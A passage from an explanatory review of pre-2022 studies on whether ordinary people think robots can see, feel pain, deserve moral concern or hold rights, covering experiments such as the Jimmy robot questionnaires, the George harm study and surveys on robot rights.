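| Did Timmy feel pain? | 6.44 | 6.15 |
| Did Jimmy see red? | 3.48 | 5.15 |
| Did Jimmy feel pain? | 2.02 | 2.54 |

Both philosophers and non-philosophers denied that the robot Jimmy felt pain. When Sytsma asked people for their reasons, they tended to mention that the robot was metal, mechanical or not biological. Non-philosophers said that Jimmy saw red, while philosophers leaned slightly toward saying that it did not.

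Sytsma and Machery built an argument on this disagreement:

1. Philosophers treat seeing red and feeling pain as two examples of subjective experience. Many also hold that this kind of state is obvious to anyone from their own case.
2. People who have this concept should treat the two states alike when they judge a robot. If they think that it has no subjective experience, they should deny it both.
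3. Non-philosophers denied that the robot felt pain but said that it saw red.
4. Non-philosophers therefore do not seem to group mental states as philosophers do, and they may lack the philosophers' concept.

The conclusion matters for the "hard problem" of consciousness, which is to explain how brain activity gives rise to subjective experience. Philosophers usually say that anyone can appreciate the problem by briefly considering what it is like to see a colour or feel a pain. If most people do not class those two things together, the problem may depend on a way of thinking that philosophers learn.

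The third premise is well supported. *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (Wyrwa, 2022) lists several later studies that got the same result, including one from a project that repeated 40 of the field's experiments.

The table gives less support to the first premise than it seems to. Philosophers also rated Jimmy higher for seeing red than for feeling pain, by 1.46 points, compared with 2.61 for non-philosophers. Given the published spread of answers, the philosophers' gap is far too large to be chance. Their average for seeing red was also close to "Not sure". The two groups differed in how far they separated the two states, but the difference looks sharper than it is because their averages for seeing red fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. Philosophers also constantly meet "seeing red" as a textbook example of subjective experience, so some may have recognised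 what the question was about.

Most critics have attacked the second premise.

### What "seeing" means

The word "see" can mean having a visual experience, or it can mean picking up information about colours and shapes from light. Few people who say a supermarket scanner can "see" a barcode think that the scanner has any experience. If respondents used the word in the second sense, they could have the philosophers' concept and still say that Jimmy saw red.

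McLaughlin and Rose make this objection with the example of butterflies. A butterfly can see that a flower is yellow, but they doubt that there is anything it is like to be a butterfly. They also mention blindsight, a condition in which people respond correctly to things in front of them without any visual experience of them.

Sytsma and Machery had anticipated the objection that the question was ambiguous. They argued that if it were, people would have split between the two meanings and their answers would have formed two clusters, which they did not. McLaughlin and Rose answer that the story favours one meaning, because Jimmy's job is to pick out a box by its colour and so nearly everyone takes "seeing" to mean detecting.

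Sytsma and Eyuphan Ozdemir tried a different wording in 2019: "Did Jimmy experience red?" The average response did not differ significantly from the average for "see". This is not a good answer to the objection, because "experience" is ambiguous. Sytsma and Machery had warned against such a question in their 2010 article because, in everyday English, an experience is usually a significant encounter with something, like a frightening experience with a bear. A robot that spends its day fetching a red box might have "experienced red" in roughly that sense.

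#### Letting people choose another word

Brian Fiala, Arico and Shaun Nichols (2014) thought people had said Jimmy "saw" because the questionnaire gave them no other way to say that the robot had processed the colour. The researchers let people tick any statements that seemed right, including that Jimmy "detected green", "saw green" and "identified the green box". For the robot, 7 of 25 people (28%) ticked "saw green", against 16 of 28 (57%) for Timmy.

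Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, replied that something must be wrong with a questionnaire on which barely half of respondents say that a sighted student saw the colour of a box. Only half ticked "detected" for Timmy too. Sytsma suspected the wording, because the first two statements mentioned only a colour and the others mentioned a box. Four new versions, with samples of 85 to 127, changed one thing after another:

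- With the original wording and only non-philosophers, 42% said that Jimmy saw the colour.
- With "saw the blue box" in place of "saw blue", slightly more than half did.
- With "saw" at the top of the list, the share rose again.
- With "detected" removed, it was about 69%, to judge from the published test statistic.

Most people are therefore willing to say that a robot sees, even when they can instead say that it "located" or "identified" the box. But Sytsma suggests that people treat "detect" and "see" as near-synonyms in this context and may tick only one of them. If so, the people who said that Jimmy saw the box may have meant little more than that it detected the box, as McLaughlin and Rose claim.

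Sytsma and Machery could accept this and still defend their conclusion. Perhaps ordinary people have only one idea of seeing, and it includes nothing about what seeing is like. People's answers about Jimmy don't show which account is right, because they would say that he saw red whether they had only this simpler idea or had both and used the simpler one.

### Smells, pleasantness and purpose

Sytsma and Machery proposed that people sort mental states by valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant for whoever has it, rather than by whether it involves subjective experience. Pain is unpleasant and seeing red is neither, so people would deny that a robot feels pain but accept that it sees red.

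Researchers used smells to test whether people's answers depended on how pleasant an experience was, since smells can be pleasant, disgusting or neutral. In an online study of 106 non-philosophers, the average rating was 3.89, close to "Not sure", for whether the robot, Jimmy, smelled banana, and 3.06 for whether it felt anger. A third study asked 177 students in classrooms about three smells. Average ratings for the robot were 4.11 for banana, 4.15 for vomit and 5.31 for isoamyl acetate, a chemical whose name was unfamiliar to most students. Isoamyl acetate smells of banana, so the students were more willing to say the robot smelled something when they did not know whether the smell was pleasant.

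The unfamiliar name "isoamyl acetate" may instead have made students think of a chemical sensor, because it sounds like something a laboratory instrument would measure. "Banana" and "vomit" may have made them think of noses. Students also disagreed a good deal, even though the averages were near 4. The standard deviation for vomit was 2.30 on a scale only six points wide, so many students must have given firm answers in opposite directions.

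Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan (2013) ran two experiments on smells and emotions and found that pleasantness did not matter. People's answers depended on what they thought the robot's function was. Someone who hears that engineers built a robot to find gas leaks, for example, has a reason to think it can smell but not that it gets angry.

The second premise has a more serious problem than the dispute over "see". It assumes that people who have the concept of subjective experience will think a robot has either every kind of experience or none. But people know that machines have only the abilities their makers give them. Someone could have the philosophers' concept, believe that Jimmy's camera gives it visual experience, and still deny that it feels pain, because nobody would bother to build pain into a machine that moves boxes. If people reason this way, their answers show what they believe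 about robots but little about their concept of experience.

#### Pain as something in the body

Sytsma later gave up the idea that people sort states by pleasantness. He proposed instead that ordinary people think of colours as belonging to objects and pains as belonging to bodies. They would therefore accept that Jimmy sees red, because the red is on the box, but deny that he feels pain, because they don't think a metal arm can have pain in it.

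Studies of pain in humans give this some support. Reuter and Sytsma told people in 2020 about badly injured soldiers who behave normally during a battle, deny feeling any pain and report severe pain afterwards. Of the respondents, 70.2% chose the statement that an injured soldier has pain during the battle "but does not feel it", whereas most philosophers would say the soldiers had no pain until they felt it. In an earlier study, 65% accepted that a woman whose ankle seemed to hurt might have merely hallucinated the pain. Other researchers have found that answers like these vary with context, and some think the word "pain" has two meanings, one for the feeling and one for the bodily condition.

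If many people think of pain as something that requires flesh, asking whether a robot feels pain is a poor way to find out whether they think it has an inner life. They may say no because a robot has no flesh, whatever they think about its inner life. Questions about sadness or fear would have less of this problem, although respondents may think of those as bodily too.

### Quick reactions and considered answers

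Fiala, Arico and Nichols also propose that people ascribe mental states through two processes, which suggests that questionnaires miss part of what people think. The fast process responds to cues such as a face, a distinctive way of moving or apparent interaction. It classes the thing as an agent and inclines people to attribute many kinds of mental states to it, including pain. The slow process draws on general knowledge, such as the common belief that robots have no feelings, and can override the fast one. A respondent may therefore have an impulse to say that the shock hurt Jimmy, then reconsider and choose "Clearly no".

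The philosopher Brian Talbot had made nearly the opposite complaint, that people had answered the Jimmy questions too hastily for their answers to count. Sytsma and Machery tested this in three studies. Sytsma reports that answers in the first study did not vary with scores on a short puzzle test of whether people trust their first thought. In the second, respondents did the puzzles beforehand, to put them in a reflective mood, and in the third they read the story in a printout so poor that they had to concentrate. Most of those who got at least one puzzle right in the second study, and most people in the third, still said that Jimmy saw blue.

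These studies make it unlikely that "Jimmy saw blue" is just a careless answer. They do not test Fiala and colleagues' theory, which is mainly about feelings. To test it, researchers would need to measure people's first reaction to a robot that appears to be in pain, before they have time to reflect. In one later experiment, Jimmy had a face on a screen, which ought to trigger the fast process. People still denied that it felt pain, but they had no time limit and so could reflect before answering.

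Sytsma thinks both sides can be right, because the fast process does not seem to separate feelings from other mental states, and the slow one draws the line between them in a different place than philosophers do. So someone who tells a pollster that robots cannot feel may still flinch when somebody kicks one.

### Do ordinary people have the concept?

Wyrwa argues that none of the experiments can settle this. Seeing red and feeling pain share features other than subjective experience. Both happen without effort, for instance, and both carry information that may matter for survival. An experimenter who asks about only these two cannot tell which shared feature people are responding to or ignoring. A proper test would cover every kind of mental state that philosophers count as subjective experience, including emotions, mental images, thoughts and the sense of self, as well as mental states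 that they don't. Wyrwa checked 16 papers in the field and found that none covered the whole range.

Researchers could also explain the concept to people before testing them, as Anthony Peressini did in a paper published in 2014. He told respondents that "experiencers" have an inner life and that things such as thermostats and bread machines do not. They seemed to grasp the idea. But as Wyrwa points out, this shows how people use a concept they have just been taught and doesn't show whether they already had it.

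People may be closer to the philosophers than the Jimmy results suggest, for two reasons. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that people may have separate concepts of what pain is like and what seeing is like without having one general concept that covers both. Reuter notes that when questionnaires ask about dreaming or vivid imagining, people group these with feelings such as pain. Imagining a red box plainly happens in the mind, whereas fetching one draws attention to the box. Asking whether Jimmy could dream in colour might therefore reveal more than asking whether it saw red.

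The claim that non-philosophers lack the concept is thus unproven. The experiments do show that people judge seeing and feeling in machines differently, and that their answer about one capacity can't be taken as their answer about others. Psychologists found a similar pattern when they asked people to rate robots on long lists of capacities. People readily attributed sight to robots, but not pain.

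### What a poll about "conscious" machines measures

Asking people whether a robot is "conscious" is also difficult because the word is rare in ordinary conversation. Reuter found 21,011 uses of "consciousness" in a large collection of American English, but about 13,000 came from academic articles and scientific blogs, and many of the rest referred to being awake. In a database of tens of thousands of conversations between young people and their caregivers, "conscious" and related words came up once, when a nine-year-old read aloud a story in which a dog checks whether a sick rabbit is still conscious. The children used "hurt" 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times. Many languages have no exact equivalent of the English word "consciousness".

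Respondents therefore have to decide for themselves what the question means. One who takes "conscious" to mean switched on and responsive may say yes about any robot that turns its head when someone speaks, while another who takes it to mean capable of suffering may say no about the same robot. If the share who answer yes changes from one year to the next, the cause could be a change in how people use the word.

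Adding a definition helps, but as in Peressini's experiment, some respondents will be giving an opinion on an idea they met seconds earlier. Asking about particular states in everyday words, which Reuter recommends for research on ordinary concepts, avoids this problem. The results then depend heavily on which states are chosen. People would have seemed to see experience in robots if a survey about Jimmy had asked only about sight, but not if it had asked only about pain. Asking about several states, including some with no obvious connection to flesh, would come closest to the question pollsters usually have in mind.

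### What experts thought

Philosophers and consciousness researchers do use "conscious" to mean subjective experience, so their answers are easier to interpret.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 82% rejected or leaned against the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 3% accepted or leaned toward it. They were much more divided about future systems, with 39% accepting or leaning toward the view that these could be conscious and 27% rejecting or leaning against it. The remaining third took neither side.

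People who believe the mind is physical can still disagree about whether a robot could feel pain. In the same survey, 52% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and 32% leaned the other way. McLaughlin and Rose hold that human beings are wholly material and that a machine could in principle have feelings, because they think people are a kind of machine. But McLaughlin favours the view that a robot with a silicon brain could never feel anything, because it would be made of the wrong material. Respondents who gave "metal" as their reason for denying that Jimmy felt pain were therefore giving a kind of reason that some professional philosophers also take seriously.

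In 2018 and 2019, Jolien Francken and colleagues surveyed people who had attended a conference on consciousness. About two-thirds thought that machines such as robots could have consciousness, either now or in the future. Several things could explain why this is higher than the PhilPapers figure of 39%. The conference drew people from several disciplines, including some who study consciousness in the laboratory, and it may have attracted people who think that science can explain consciousness. The question also combined present and future machines, so someone who was sure that no existing robot was conscious could still answer yes.

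## Did people think a machine could be wronged?

People surveyed before 2022 usually gave machines little moral standing, but they cared more about a robot when a story described it as having feelings. Psychologists' leading explanation is that people think only things that can feel can be wronged. Experiments with machines support part of this explanation. They also suggest an influence in the opposite direction, because reading about someone hurting or helping a robot can make people slightly more willing to say it feels.

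### Experience and moral patiency

*Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) sets out the best-known version of the hypothesis, which is that people treat a being as a moral patient if they credit it with experience, and as a moral agent if they credit it with agency. An adult human has both, and so can be a victim or a culprit. A puppy is only a patient, since we protect it from harm but do not blame it for injustice. A company is nearly the reverse, with responsibilities but few rights. The hypothesis predicts that people will see a robot that seems to plan without feeling anything in much the same way as a company.

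Gray, Young and Waytz make the stronger claim that people understand every moral wrong through one mental template, in which someone acts intentionally and someone else suffers. If one of the two is missing, people tend to supply it, a process called dyadic completion. Someone who sees what looks like cruelty will therefore tend to see a victim, even where there may be none.

The stronger claim can be false even if the basic hypothesis is true. For example, a person may think that only beings with feelings can be wronged and still think it wrong to smash a statue.

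Much of the original evidence came from the question about harm in the 2007 Harvard survey. Gray, Young and Waytz treat the answers as judgements about moral rights, but *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa, 2017) points out that it is unclear what "harming" means for something that cannot feel pain. Other support came from differences between people, but this evidence is also only correlational. For example, people who scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire saw less experience in adults, children and animals.

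### Sacrificing a robot to save people

In 2019 Sari Nijssen and colleagues tested whether describing a robot as having feelings makes people less willing to sacrifice it. Participants read dilemmas in which they could save a group of injured humans by putting one individual at risk. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a robot that was obviously a machine. According to *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a press release from Radboud University in the Netherlands, people were less likely to sacrifice a robot for anonymous humans when the story presented it as a conscious being with thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions. They also found the choice harder the more human the robot seemed.

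The news site Science Daily headlined its summary "Robot saved, people take the hit", which The Outline rightly called an overstatement. The experiment compared one description of a robot with another, and a description can make people less willing to sacrifice a robot even if most of them would still save the humans.

The result fits the hypothesis that people feel moral concern for things they believe have feelings. But a story about a robot's inner life also gives the robot thoughts and makes it a character the reader knows, while the injured people remain anonymous. Some respondents may have spared the robot because it was familiar.

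Asking people to imagine a machine's point of view seems to have less effect. *Extending perspective taking to nonhuman animals and AI* reports two experiments in which people took the perspective of a farmed pig or an intelligent artificial entity. The researchers found no evidence that the exercise changed moral attitudes overall. Since it did not work for pigs either, the result may be due more to the exercise than to how people view machines.

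### Does intelligence count as well?

In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) argued from a series of experiments that ordinary people judge moral standing by two independent cues, the capacity for pain and pleasure and the complexity of a being's thought and way of life. Some philosophers base moral standing on the first and others on the second, and the paper argued that both traditions grew out of this feature of everyday moral thinking. On this account, making a robot cleverer could lead people to see it as more of a moral patient, even if its capacity for feeling did not change.

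On this account, people could give an unfeeling but intelligent robot some moral standing. Theriault and Young (2014) instead summarise the argument as saying that agency and experience are both "essential" to moral standing, which would leave the same robot with none. The phrase "independent cues" suggests the weaker reading, in which either capacity adds some moral standing by itself.

Sytsma and Machery also define agency differently from the Harvard survey, because they include the complexity of a being's "lifestyle". A warehouse robot may plan better than a chimpanzee, but it does little besides its work and has no allies, rivals or offspring, as a chimpanzee does. It might therefore gain little moral standing even if people do count agency.

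The kind of harm may matter too. In *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, a later study of humans and animals, people who saw more agency in a being were more inclined to judge killing it worse than torturing it, while those who saw more experience in it were more inclined to judge torture worse. If people think about machines in the same way, researchers who ask only about cruelty will miss any concern that comes from a machine's intelligence. They would also have to ask about destroying the machine or erasing its memory.

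There is more evidence that people's moral consideration for machines depends on whether the machines seem to feel than on whether they seem intelligent, but not enough to rule intelligence out. In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) list studies in which people gave artificial entities more consideration if they had emotional capacities, but also if they had mental capacities more generally or seemed to act autonomously. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which changing an entity's apparent patiency changed how much agency people saw in it, but changing its apparent agency did not change how much patiency they saw.

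### George and the scalpel

Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, asked whether harming something makes people see more mind in it. In four of their experiments, people attributed more mind to a patient in a vegetative state, a robot or a corpse when someone intentionally harmed them than when nobody did.

Respondents read about George, a complex social robot with "surprising emotional capabilities", which could detect emotions and express several of its own. In one version, its caretaker, Dr Richardson, regularly re-oiled its circuits. In the other, he regularly stabbed its sensors with a scalpel because he envied its creator. People who read about the stabbing were more willing to say that George could feel pain. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, Adrian Ward draws the bold conclusion that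 "morality creates minds", rather than minds creating morality.

Accidental harm did not produce the effect in the same way, as dyadic completion would predict, since an accident has no culprit. In a fifth experiment, respondents attributed less mind to victims whom people already regarded as conscious after reading about harm to them, a familiar form of dehumanisation. If people came to see machines as conscious, cruelty toward machines might therefore lead people to attribute less mind to them.

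Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated the George experiment twice with online participants, 429 the first time and 677 the second. They registered their plans in August and October 2020, so this is early work despite its publication date. They also added a version of George that had no emotional abilities. Respondents rated their agreement that George could feel pain from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"):

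| What people read about George | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shows emotions, harmed | 2.95 | 2.73 |
| Shows emotions, not harmed | 2.61 | 2.14 |
| No emotional abilities, harmed | 2.09 | 1.57 |
| No emotional abilities, not harmed | 1.84 | 1.34 |

Harm raised the ratings in both experiments, but only by 0.2 to 0.6 points. George's emotional abilities made a bigger difference, about 0.8 points in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second. Every average was well below the midpoint of 4. The stabbing made people deny George's pain less firmly, but it did not persuade most of them that George felt any.

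Part of this small effect may come from the wording. In the original story, Richardson stabs George's sensors but oils its circuits, and sensors are the part of a robot that might let it feel something. Readers may also have reasoned that nobody would bother to torment a machine that could not be hurt. But the effect does not depend entirely on this text, since *Seeing the mind of robots* (Kuster and Swiderska, 2020) used pictures and also found that people saw more mind in robots that were harmed.

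The experiments did not support the wider claim that harm makes people see more mind overall. Wieringa and colleagues averaged George's ratings across a list of capacities, including fear and planning, and found no difference between the harmed and unharmed robot. Among people who gave George the same pain rating, those who had read about the stabbing credited it with slightly less mind. The researchers suggest that people may have an automatic impulse to see a victim and then talk themselves out of it, or may deny the robot a mind to make the harm seem acceptable. Both explanations are guesses, because the experiments did not measure people's first reactions.

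#### Wrong without a victim

The same experiments show that people can condemn harm to a robot without thinking it suffers. Most people doubted that George felt pain, yet the stabbing averaged 2.33 in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second on a scale from 1 ("extremely wrong") to 7 ("extremely right"). The kind treatment averaged just over 5.

Respondents in the first experiment could have thought that Richardson was wronging George's creator by damaging his work. The researchers removed that possibility in the second experiment by making Richardson the creator. He hurt George because he was bored with maintaining it, and people still judged the stabbing wrong. They also rated him as much less kind and helpful in general than a Richardson who looked after his robot, so they may have been condemning what the act revealed about his character.

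The hypothesis also predicts that stabbing the robot should seem worse if it has emotions. The ratings differed in that direction, but the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment (p = .079 and .082). Two nonsignificant differences in the same direction could reflect a small real effect. Even so, people's judgments of how wrong the stabbing was depended far more on what Richardson did than on George's emotional abilities.

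This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people see a suffering victim in every wrong. Its defenders can reply that people saw one for a moment. Earlier research gives this some support, since people saw more victims in acts that seem immoral but hurt nobody when they had to answer quickly. But surveys measure considered answers, and a survey that covers only whether harming a robot is wrong cannot show how many people think the robot itself is wronged. Harris and Anthis mention a 2020 study in which people rated abuse of a robot about as unacceptable as abuse of a human. Unless participants were also asked who was wronged, this is poor evidence that they think robots and humans have equal moral standing.

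### Repairing a robot

Tanibe and colleagues tested whether kindness has the same effect as cruelty. They sent a Japanese questionnaire to acquaintances and analysed answers from 129 people, half of them aged 20 or younger. Each read about HK-12, a relative's humanlike housework robot, which had broken down and was moving its arms meaninglessly. They then read one of four endings, in which either the respondent or the relative repaired the robot or only moved it to the next room.

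People who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves rated it more capable of feeling pleasure than people who imagined moving it (p = .004). When the relative did the repairing, the ratings showed no such difference (p = .87). The researchers suggest that people are more aware of their own good intentions than of someone else's, and so feel more need for the recipient to be able to enjoy the help.

People who imagined the repair also agreed more with statements such as "It is morally wrong to harm HK-12" and were more reluctant to throw the robot away. They were no more reluctant to hit it with a bat, but reluctance to do that was high whichever ending people had read.

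The experiment was small, with about 32 people for each ending, and several of the results were marginal. The effect of repairing the robot oneself was not statistically significant across all the feelings on the questionnaire, rather than pleasure alone (p = .087). The repair version also told respondents that they "worried about" HK-12, while the other version mentioned no concern. Imagining that worry may itself have led them to rate the robot more warmly. A repaired robot presumably works again, which might also make it seem more capable, although that should have raised the ratings when the relative repaired it too.

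#### Which comes first?

Tanibe and colleagues conclude that imagining helping the robot led people to attribute pleasure to it, which then made them more protective of it. Their statistics are consistent with that order but do not establish it. Respondents rated the robot's feelings and its moral standing in the same sitting, so imagining the help could have made them protective first and more willing to attribute pleasure afterwards.

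Nijssen's dilemmas suggest that describing a robot as having feelings can produce moral concern. The stories about George and HK-12 suggest that moral treatment can produce a belief in feelings. Both can be true, and the two effects may reinforce each other. Someone who repairs an old robot vacuum cleaner may start to think of it as grateful, find it harder to throw away, and grow fonder of it by keeping it. A survey that finds a correlation between perceived feelings and moral concern cannot show how much of it comes from each process.

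Some philosophers, including Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, argue that a machine's moral standing should depend on how people relate to it rather than on its internal properties. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* tested a psychological version of this idea by showing people images made by an AI system. Seeing the art had no significant effect on the moral standing they gave the system, so contact with a machine's work is apparently not enough. Imagined care or cruelty may matter because it casts the machine as a beneficiary or a victim.

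### Further out than an apple tree

Each of these experiments concerned a single robot with a name or a story. Pauketat and Anthis (2022) studied concern for machines in general in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, using the idea of a moral circle, the boundary around the beings that people think deserve moral concern. In 2021, 283 American online participants placed 12 entities in an inner circle, in an outer circle, at the fringes of moral concern or outside the boundary. The entities included a family member, a refugee, a murderer, a chimpanzee, a chicken, an apple tree, a coral reef, a robot and an AI.

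On average, people placed the robot and the AI further out than the apple tree and the murderer. Few people can have believed that an apple tree feels more than a murderer, so they must have based the ranking on more than perceived experience. A murderer is a human being with some basic rights, and a tree is alive and part of nature, while a machine is neither human nor alive.

A factor analysis of the answers supports this. The apple tree, the robot and the AI formed their own group, so people who showed moral concern for one tended to show it for the others. Some people may simply extend moral concern widely. But the robot and the AI were also associated with a second group of answers, about fairness to machines and the worth of their future feelings. Beliefs about feelings therefore seem to be one influence among several.

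An overall score for the size of someone's moral circle would hide differences in what they care about most. In 2021, Joshua Rottman and colleagues compared concern for nature with concern for people from stigmatised groups. Some respondents valued animals and ecosystems more than those people and others did the reverse, but both groups expressed similar total concern. Two people with the same overall score may likewise differ greatly in how much moral concern they have for a robot.

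The American sample was liberal on average, and 39% owned a robot or AI device, so it cannot show where the general public would place machines. Respondents also disagreed with one another. Pauketat and Anthis sorted them by their moral attitudes and emotions toward AI and found 63 who were comparatively warm and inclusive, 110 in the middle and 110 who granted machines little on almost every measure.

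### What a robot might deserve

A moral circle gives each entity one position, although people may think a robot deserves some kinds of treatment and not others. Jaime Banks and Nicholas Bowman therefore built a scale to measure the perceived moral patiency of social robots, which are robots designed to interact with people. They based it on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into several kinds. Its items ask how far a robot deserves consideration of six kinds:

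- **Care:** kindness and protection from harm
- **Fairness:** just treatment, without cheating
- **Loyalty:** the faithfulness owed to a member of one's group
- **Authority:** respect for its position or role
- **Purity:** freedom from degrading or defiling treatment
- **Liberty:** freedom from domination

A respondent might think that a hospital robot has no feelings to hurt, but that patients should respect its instructions and nobody should smear it with filth. She would give it low ratings for care and higher ones for authority and purity. A questionnaire only about pain and cruelty would not detect the last two views. Gray, Young and Waytz would expect people to understand disrespect and defilement as harm to someone, but this scale leaves open whether they do.

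Respondents may give high scores for good reasons that do not make the robot a moral patient. For example, a respondent may want people to respect the hospital robot because it speaks for the doctors, and to keep it clean because patients could catch an infection.

### Machines as they are and machines that feel

When people place "a robot" in their moral circle, most are presumably judging the machines they know or have seen in films. When they answer a question about a sentient robot, like those in the 2021 AIMS survey, they have to assume that it can feel. People who strongly support treating sentient machines with respect may therefore not care about the robots in their homes, and those who place a robot farther out in their moral circle than an apple tree might still respond to a machine they believed to be in pain.

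Pauketat and Anthis asked people separately about the AIs of 2021 and future AIs. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated the mental capacities of current AIs at 36 on average and those of future AIs at 55, and they attributed more emotion in particular to the future ones. They were also asked whether the feelings of artificial beings are worth the same as human feelings. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("definitely"), the average answer was 1.92 for current AIs and 3.15 for future ones.

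A low answer to the question about current AIs is ambiguous because the question assumes that they have feelings. Someone who thinks they have none may choose "not at all" for that reason. The answer for future machines was higher but still below the midpoint. It is more informative, though some respondents will have doubted that future machines would have feelings either. So people do not necessarily value a machine's feelings as highly as human feelings, even when a question takes the machine's feelings for granted.

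People who read a story about a particular robot do not always assume that it feels. The text about George said that it could detect and show emotions, so readers could still think that it was only simulating them. In a pretest with 75 people, Wieringa and colleagues found that this George averaged 3.25 out of 7 for its capacity to experience feelings, compared with 1.48 for the George without emotional abilities. The description raised the rating, but readers remained sceptical. Nijssen's stories, which presented a robot as conscious and feeling its own pain, came closer to stipulating feelings. Researchers who want to know what people think they owe to a feeling machine should check whether participants accepted that it felt.

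### How little evidence there was

Scholars wrote far more about whether machines deserve moral consideration than about what the public thought. In August and September 2020, Harris and Anthis searched four scientific databases and Google Scholar. They screened 2,692 results, including duplicates, and kept 294 books, papers and other items. Philosophers or ethicists led 82 of these and legal scholars led 49, while psychologists led only 20.

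The scholars were fairly sympathetic to moral consideration for artificial entities. The reviewers scored the position taken in 192 of the items from 1 (forceful opposition) to 5 (forceful support), and the average was 3.8. Computer scientists and engineers averaged 2.6. These figures don't measure public opinion, and they probably overstate support among academics as a whole, because many who find the subject absurd never write about it.

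Only five papers had surveyed people on whether artificial entities might warrant moral consideration in the future. The share who agreed with a favourable statement ranged from 9.4% to 70%. Respondents included students, online participants and members of the World Transhumanist Association, who favour using technology to transform the human condition. The countries and question wording also varied, and Harris and Anthis concluded that general trends were difficult to extract.

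## Did people want machines to have rights or legal protection?

Most people who answered surveys before 2022 opposed giving machines legal or political rights, such as the right to own property or vote. They were more willing to protect machines from cruelty, and in late 2021 three-quarters of Americans with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect.

The subject had been in the news in 2017, when the European Parliament considered a draft report that proposed treating advanced robots as "electronic persons" and Saudi Arabia gave honorary citizenship to a robot called Sophia. The European proposal concerned legal personhood, which allows an entity to have legal rights and duties. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) points out that companies and the Whanganui River in New Zealand have this status. A person may therefore want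 robots to have legal rights only so that accident victims can claim damages from them, or may think that a robot could suffer and still not want it to own property.

### A petition for robot rights

*Attitudes, Prior Interaction, and Petitioner Credibility Predict Support for Considering the Rights of Robots* (Spence, Edwards and Edwards, 2018) reports a study of 167 undergraduates who watched a video in which either a human or Pepper, a humanoid robot, asked them to sign a petition to consider the rights of robots. According to Anthis and colleagues, 46% said they would sign. Students were more likely to agree if they had dealt with robots before, viewed them less negatively and found the petitioner credible. Whether the petitioner was a human or a robot made no significant difference, but with only about 80 students for each, the study could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points.

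The 46% is hard to interpret. A person can support considering robots' rights without wanting to grant any, and the figure doesn't show which rights the students had in mind. Agreeing to a petition in a study also has no consequences for the person who agrees.

### Eleven rights and four texts

Lima and colleagues asked about specific rights. They recruited 1,270 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online work, and had each of them rate eleven statements about future robots or AI programs. The answers ran from "strongly disagree", scored as −2, to "strongly agree", scored as 2. Participants then read one of four short texts about legal rights and rated all eleven again:

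| Right | Average before reading | Average after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruel treatment and punishment | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| A nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
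| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

Only protection from cruelty scored above zero, and its average was much closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "somewhat agree". Support was lower when the statement called this protection a "right". Lima and colleagues suggest that people opposed cruelty to machines but did not think giving machines a right was a sensible way to prevent it.

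The idea of such a right came from Kate Darling, a researcher who had proposed legal protection for social robots. She argued that people who are cruel to lifelike robots may become crueler to one another. Someone can accept this argument while being sure that robots feel nothing. The low score for a right to life fits this reading. People who slightly favoured protecting a machine from cruelty on average firmly opposed a rule that would stop its owner from switching it off.

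All four texts raised support. These are the average gains across the eleven rights, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely answers spread:

- Examples of non-humans with legal rights, such as companies and the Whanganui River: 0.44
- An explanation that the law does not reserve personhood for humans: 0.28
- A statement that scholars disagree about what personhood requires: 0.14
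- Examples of humans who have had fewer rights than others, such as slaves, women and children: 0.13

The examples of non-humans did most to raise support for suing, entering contracts and holding assets. The text mentioned that companies can sue and sign contracts, which probably persuaded readers that a thing can hold such rights without being human. Nothing in it suggested that robots feel. After reading, people on average still opposed ten of the eleven rights. About 17% of those who had opposed the rights overall ended up in favour.

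Some of the increase may have nothing to do with the texts. The experiment had no group that answered twice without reading an argument, and participants could have guessed that the researchers hoped for more support. Lima and colleagues play down this possibility because the answers moved in the same direction for every right, but participants trying to please them would have answered that way too. The differences between the four groups are better evidence that the texts had an effect, because every group answered twice. The researchers also acknowledge that the texts were somewhat one-sided. A text about the dangers of robot rights might have moved people the other way.

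A smaller sample of 164 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and region, ranked the rights in much the same order before reading.

### Which rights people would grant, and why

De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2021), in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, asked 200 American online workers in April 2020 which rights they would grant robots and what would persuade them to grant more. Lima's participants had answered only the first question. De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022), in a longer article with the same title, added 97 people from Europe and 142 from Asia, who answered in May 2021.

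The list had 20 rights, most of them taken from international human rights agreements and reworded for machines. The right to food became access to energy, the right to health became "updates and maintenance", and the ban on torture became a right not to be abused. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). A factor analysis divided the rights into two groups:

| Group | Examples | Average out of 7 |
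|---|---|---|
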